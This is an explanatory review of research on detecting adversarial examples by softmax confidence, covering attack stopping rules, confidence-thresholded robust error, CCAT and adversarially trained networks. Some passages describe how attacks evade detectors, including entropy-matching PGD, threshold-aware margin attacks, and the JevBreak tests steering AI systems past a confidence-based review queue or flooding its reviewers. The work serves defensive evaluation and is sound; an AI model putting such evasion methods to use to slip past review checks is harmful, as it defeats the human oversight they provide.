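The attacker chooses where the attack stops, for instance through the margin κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack. If only two classes matter, κ = 0 gives a confidence of about 0.5 and κ = 5 gives 0.993. Cinà and colleagues describe a trade-off between a confident misclassification and a small change to the input. But if the evaluator only sets a maximum change, an attack that crosses the decision boundary early can use the rest of the permitted change to raise confidence without penalty. Formento and colleagues note that text attackers can also go on to maximise confidence in the wrong answer once their word substitutions have changed the model's output.

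### Two studies with opposite results

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, found that confidence usually detects attacks almost perfectly. They measured confidence as the gap between the two highest probabilities. They ran four attacks on four image classifiers and compared 9,000 clean images with 9,000 attacked ones in each test. The AUC was between 0.968 and 1.000 in 15 of the 16 tests. The exception was DeepFool on an ImageNet network, where the AUC was 0.794.

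The stopping rule explains these results. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that stops once the true class has fallen to 0.49 and another has reached 0.51. The average gap was between 0.79 and 0.99 on clean images, but below 0.1 after 14 of the 16 attacks. For DeepFool on the ImageNet network it was 0.415. Even BIM, a form of PGD, left an average gap of at most 0.018, so the version they tested evidently stopped at the boundary instead of running for a fixed number of steps.

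They also used a search that mutates and recombines images to find inputs that existing attacks rarely produce, including adversarial examples misclassified with a gap above 0.7. On one CIFAR-10 network, 97.5% of these unusual inputs got past an existing defence, compared with 5.5% of the ordinary ones.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, had already found the reverse of the 2020 result. They attacked test images with 80 steps of PGD. They also took images of random noise, which belong to no class, and used 200 steps of PGD to maximise the network's confidence in any class at all. The table gives results for networks with ordinary training. (SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.)

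| Training data | Confidence, clean images | Confidence, attacked images | AUC, attacked images | AUC, plain noise | AUC, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.358 | 0.998 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.943 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.034 | 0.827 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

Confidence scores could separate plain noise from real images, sometimes very well. After PGD optimised the noise, almost every noise image had higher confidence than almost every real one. Treating low confidence as a sign of noise therefore gave a ROC AUC far below the 0.5 expected from random scores.

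Hein and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and up to 0.1 (about 26 levels out of 255) for attacked images on the other datasets. These large limits made it easier for PGD to raise confidence, but later studies found the same reversal with a limit of 8 levels.

Hein and colleagues also proved that an attacker can push a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1 by multiplying almost any input by a large enough number. Changing the temperature doesn't prevent this, because a larger multiplier makes up for it. The theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, because their pixel values have a limited range. But when Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images and then forced them back into the valid range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

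Training networks to give low confidence on optimised noise raised the AUC for such noise to at least 0.992. The AUC for attacked test images, which were not used in training, rose to between 0.27 and 0.78.

### Choosing the direction afterwards

If attacked images have unusually high confidence, a detector could flag high confidence instead of low. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) tried both on the same PGD images in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They attacked one network from an ensemble of ten, with changes of up to 8 levels, and kept only the images that fooled it. One of their scores was the entropy of the attacked network's output, which is high when the probabilities are even and low when one class dominates.

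The entropy score did worse than chance at detecting attacked images when they were assumed to have higher entropy, but better than any other score tested when they were assumed to have lower entropy. The second AUC is 1 minus the first.

Schweighofer and colleagues warn that the second result isn't a defence, because it relies on knowing that the attack had made the network very confident. A defender has to choose whether to flag high or low confidence before the attack arrives. On the same networks and with the same limit, FGSM raised entropy, so a detector set up for PGD would tend to miss FGSM images. It would also raise false alarms on the clean images that the network classifies most confidently.

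An attacker could also evade the reversed rule with a version of PGD, suggested by Schweighofer and colleagues, that keeps the entropy close to its value on the original image.

Scores that compared the attacked network with the rest of the ensemble mostly beat chance without any reversal. But the attack targeted only one network, and the researchers didn't test an attack on all ten.

### Confidence as a measure of attack strength

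Researchers often call an adversarial example "strong" if the network misclassifies it with high confidence. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) give two reasons against this in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*.

Confidence stops rising long before an attack stops increasing the highest logit. In one experiment, an ImageNet network labelled three altered versions of an arctic fox photograph "radio", all with a confidence of 1. Their highest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000, while no genuine image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52. A follow-up, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019), averaged results from 1,000 adversarial examples over 100 attack steps. Confidence reached 100% after a couple of steps, while the highest logit kept growing.

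An attacker can also make a strong example look weak by raising two wrong classes together. Logits of 20.4 and 20, with every other class at 0, give a confidence of 0.60, and so do logits of 1,000.4 and 1,000. This problem would occur even in exact arithmetic, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, although Ozbulak and colleagues attribute both problems to limited numerical precision.

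Attack strength was measured by how often the adversarial examples transferred from one network to another. When the attack raised two classes together, confidence stayed near 0.6 throughout while transfer kept increasing. But the attacks had no limit on how much they could change an image, so some of the extra transfer may come from larger changes.

The 2019 paper turns the extreme logits into a detector. For each class, it takes the highest logits of correctly classified training images and finds their lower and upper quartiles, Q₁ and Q₃. It then flags any input whose top logit exceeds

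Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

With k = 5, none of the genuine images exceeded this threshold on any of five networks. The rule can catch an attack that pushes an input far past the decision boundary, but a confidence of 0.99 requires a logit lead of only 4.6 over a single rival class, which ordinary images often reach. An attack that stops there would evade both this detector and one that flags low confidence. An attacker who prefers small changes would often pass the logit test without knowing about it. This matters because Ozbulak and colleagues consider it unfair to the defender to assume that attackers know the defence.

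### Robust error at a fixed threshold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, stopped reporting ROC AUC for detection because a system is impractical if it rejects many clean images that it classifies correctly. Detection AUC is the share of attacked images caught, averaged over every rejection rate for clean images from 0% to 100%. Rejection rates of up to 1% have only a hundredth of the weight in that average.

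They instead fix the threshold τ so that the system rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Attacked images play no part in choosing it, so the evaluator can't adjust it to suit the attack. They then measure the confidence-thresholded robust error:

RErr(τ) = (images with a permitted version that is misclassified at confidence τ or more) / (images with any permitted version at confidence τ or more)

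The permitted versions include the original image. At τ = 0 nothing is rejected, and the measure equals the ordinary robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy.

In this example, an evaluator has already set τ to 0.8 using other images. The classifier labels all five originals correctly, and no permitted change makes it more confident in the right answer.

| Image | Confidence, original | Highest confidence in a wrong answer | Some version passes | A wrong answer passes |
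|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.98 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.95 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.90 | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| E | 0.70 | 0.65 | No | No |

Two of the four images that can pass do so with a wrong answer, so the error is 50%. The detection AUC is 21 / 25 = 0.84. If the confidences in the wrong answers were 0.60, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.78, the AUC would still be 0.84, but no wrong answer would pass, so the error would be 0%.

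The measure requires an attack that looks for confident mistakes. Cross-entropy isn't ideal, because it only lowers the true class's probability, wherever that probability goes. With ten classes, it could leave each wrong class at 0.11, and the threshold would reject the image. Stutz and colleagues therefore maximise the largest probability of any wrong class. They also keep a step only if it improves this value, and otherwise shrink the step size. (This objective is itself a softmax probability, so saturation can disable it and make the measured error too low.)

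Their defence, confidence-calibrated adversarial training or CCAT, teaches a network to become unsure as an image moves away from the original. The training target for an attacked image mixes the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ, where

λ = (1 − distance / ε)^ρ

With ρ = 10, λ is already down to 0.001 halfway to the limit. The table compares versions of CCAT with ordinary and adversarial training, under attacks that change each pixel by up to about 8 levels:

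| Training | SVHN, detection AUC | SVHN, thresholded error | CIFAR-10, detection AUC | CIFAR-10, thresholded error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 99.9% | 0.20 | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | 54.9% | 0.65 | 60.9% |
| CCAT, ρ = 1 | 0.74 | 43.0% | 0.63 | 72.4% |
| CCAT, ρ = 6 | 0.64 | 32.8% | 0.54 | 69.8% |
| CCAT, ρ = 10 | 0.67 | 38.5% | 0.60 | 63.0% |

On SVHN, choosing CCAT's ρ by AUC would lead to ρ = 1, although ρ = 6 lets through about a quarter fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and CCAT with ρ = 1 have almost the same AUC, but their error rates differ by more than 11 percentage points.

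Even with a fixed threshold, a weak attack can mislead an evaluator. On SVHN, the confidence attack gave CCAT an error of 4.0% with 40 steps and 22.8% with 1,000. Taking the worst result for each image over seven attacks with 84 starts raised the error to 39.1%. Adversarial training had errors of 38.4%, 49.9% and 56.0% on the same three tests. The 40-step attack alone would therefore have shown CCAT ahead by 34.4 percentage points, about twice its 16.9-point lead in the worst-case test.

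CCAT has an advantage against attacks it wasn't trained on. When attacks were limited by the overall length of the change to the input, its error was 29.0% on SVHN and 52.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.4% and 98.4% for adversarial training.

### Adversarially trained networks

The strongest evidence that confidence can reveal an attack comes from networks that are already hard to fool. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained versions of the same designs. Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when wrong than when right. The adversarially trained networks were less confident in general, and especially in their errors. Their confidence could separate correctly classified clean images from images that PGD had made them misclassify, while the ordinary networks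 failed completely at this.

A likely reason is that a small change to the image changes the logits of an adversarially trained network less than those of a normally trained one. PGD then often reaches its perturbation limit soon after crossing the decision boundary, so the limit has the same effect as stopping the attack early.

Stutz and colleagues tested detection against attacks that aim for high confidence. Adversarial training raised the detection AUC from about 0.2 to between 0.55 and 0.65, a clear improvement, but detection was still poor. More than half of the images that could pass the confidence threshold could still pass it with a wrong answer.

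Grabinski and colleagues found no such advantage under Square Attack, where ordinary networks detected errors about as well as adversarially trained ones. They suspect that adversarially trained networks overfit to the gradient attacks used in training. A simpler explanation for at least part of this result is that Square Attack, as they describe it, stops altering the image once the label flips, so it leaves low confidence on ordinary networks too.

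### Attacks that take the threshold into account

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out that detectors that seem effective against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. It concludes that evidence for a detector has to include a test against an attack designed to evade it.

One way to design such an attack is to build the threshold into its objective. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) does this for detectors that give each image a probability p of being fake and flag it above a threshold τ. The attack works on the margin

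m = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ))

The margin is zero at the detector's actual threshold, τ. With τ = 0.9, a fake scored at 0.6 has a margin of −1.8 and already passes as real, so an attack that continued to 0.5 would be aiming for the wrong threshold. A constant κ sets how far beyond the threshold the attack should go.

A confidence threshold protects some systems much more than others. *JevBreak* (2026) tested a threshold of 0.85 on seven AI systems whose decisions an attacker tried to steer. Decisions below the threshold went to a review queue. The table gives the share of confident decisions that the attacker could change while keeping confidence at 0.85 or above.

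| System | Changed and still confident |
|---|---|
| JEV 1.13, JEV 1.14, strands-2B, clef | 0.3% to 4.9% |
| decider-4b, gpt-6-luna | about 20% |
| GLiNER2.5 | nearly 90% |

In the first group, changed answers had a median confidence between 0.61 and 0.75, so the threshold caught most of them. GLiNER2.5's changed answers had a median confidence of 0.99.

Even when they didn't change the answer, the attacks pushed between 66% and 91% of the attacked confident decisions below 0.85 confidence, so an attacker who can't change a system's answers can still overload its reviewers. Confidence-thresholded robust error doesn't count this harm, because it never treats a rejected input as an error. An evaluator who reports this metric should also report how many correct decisions an attacker can force into review.
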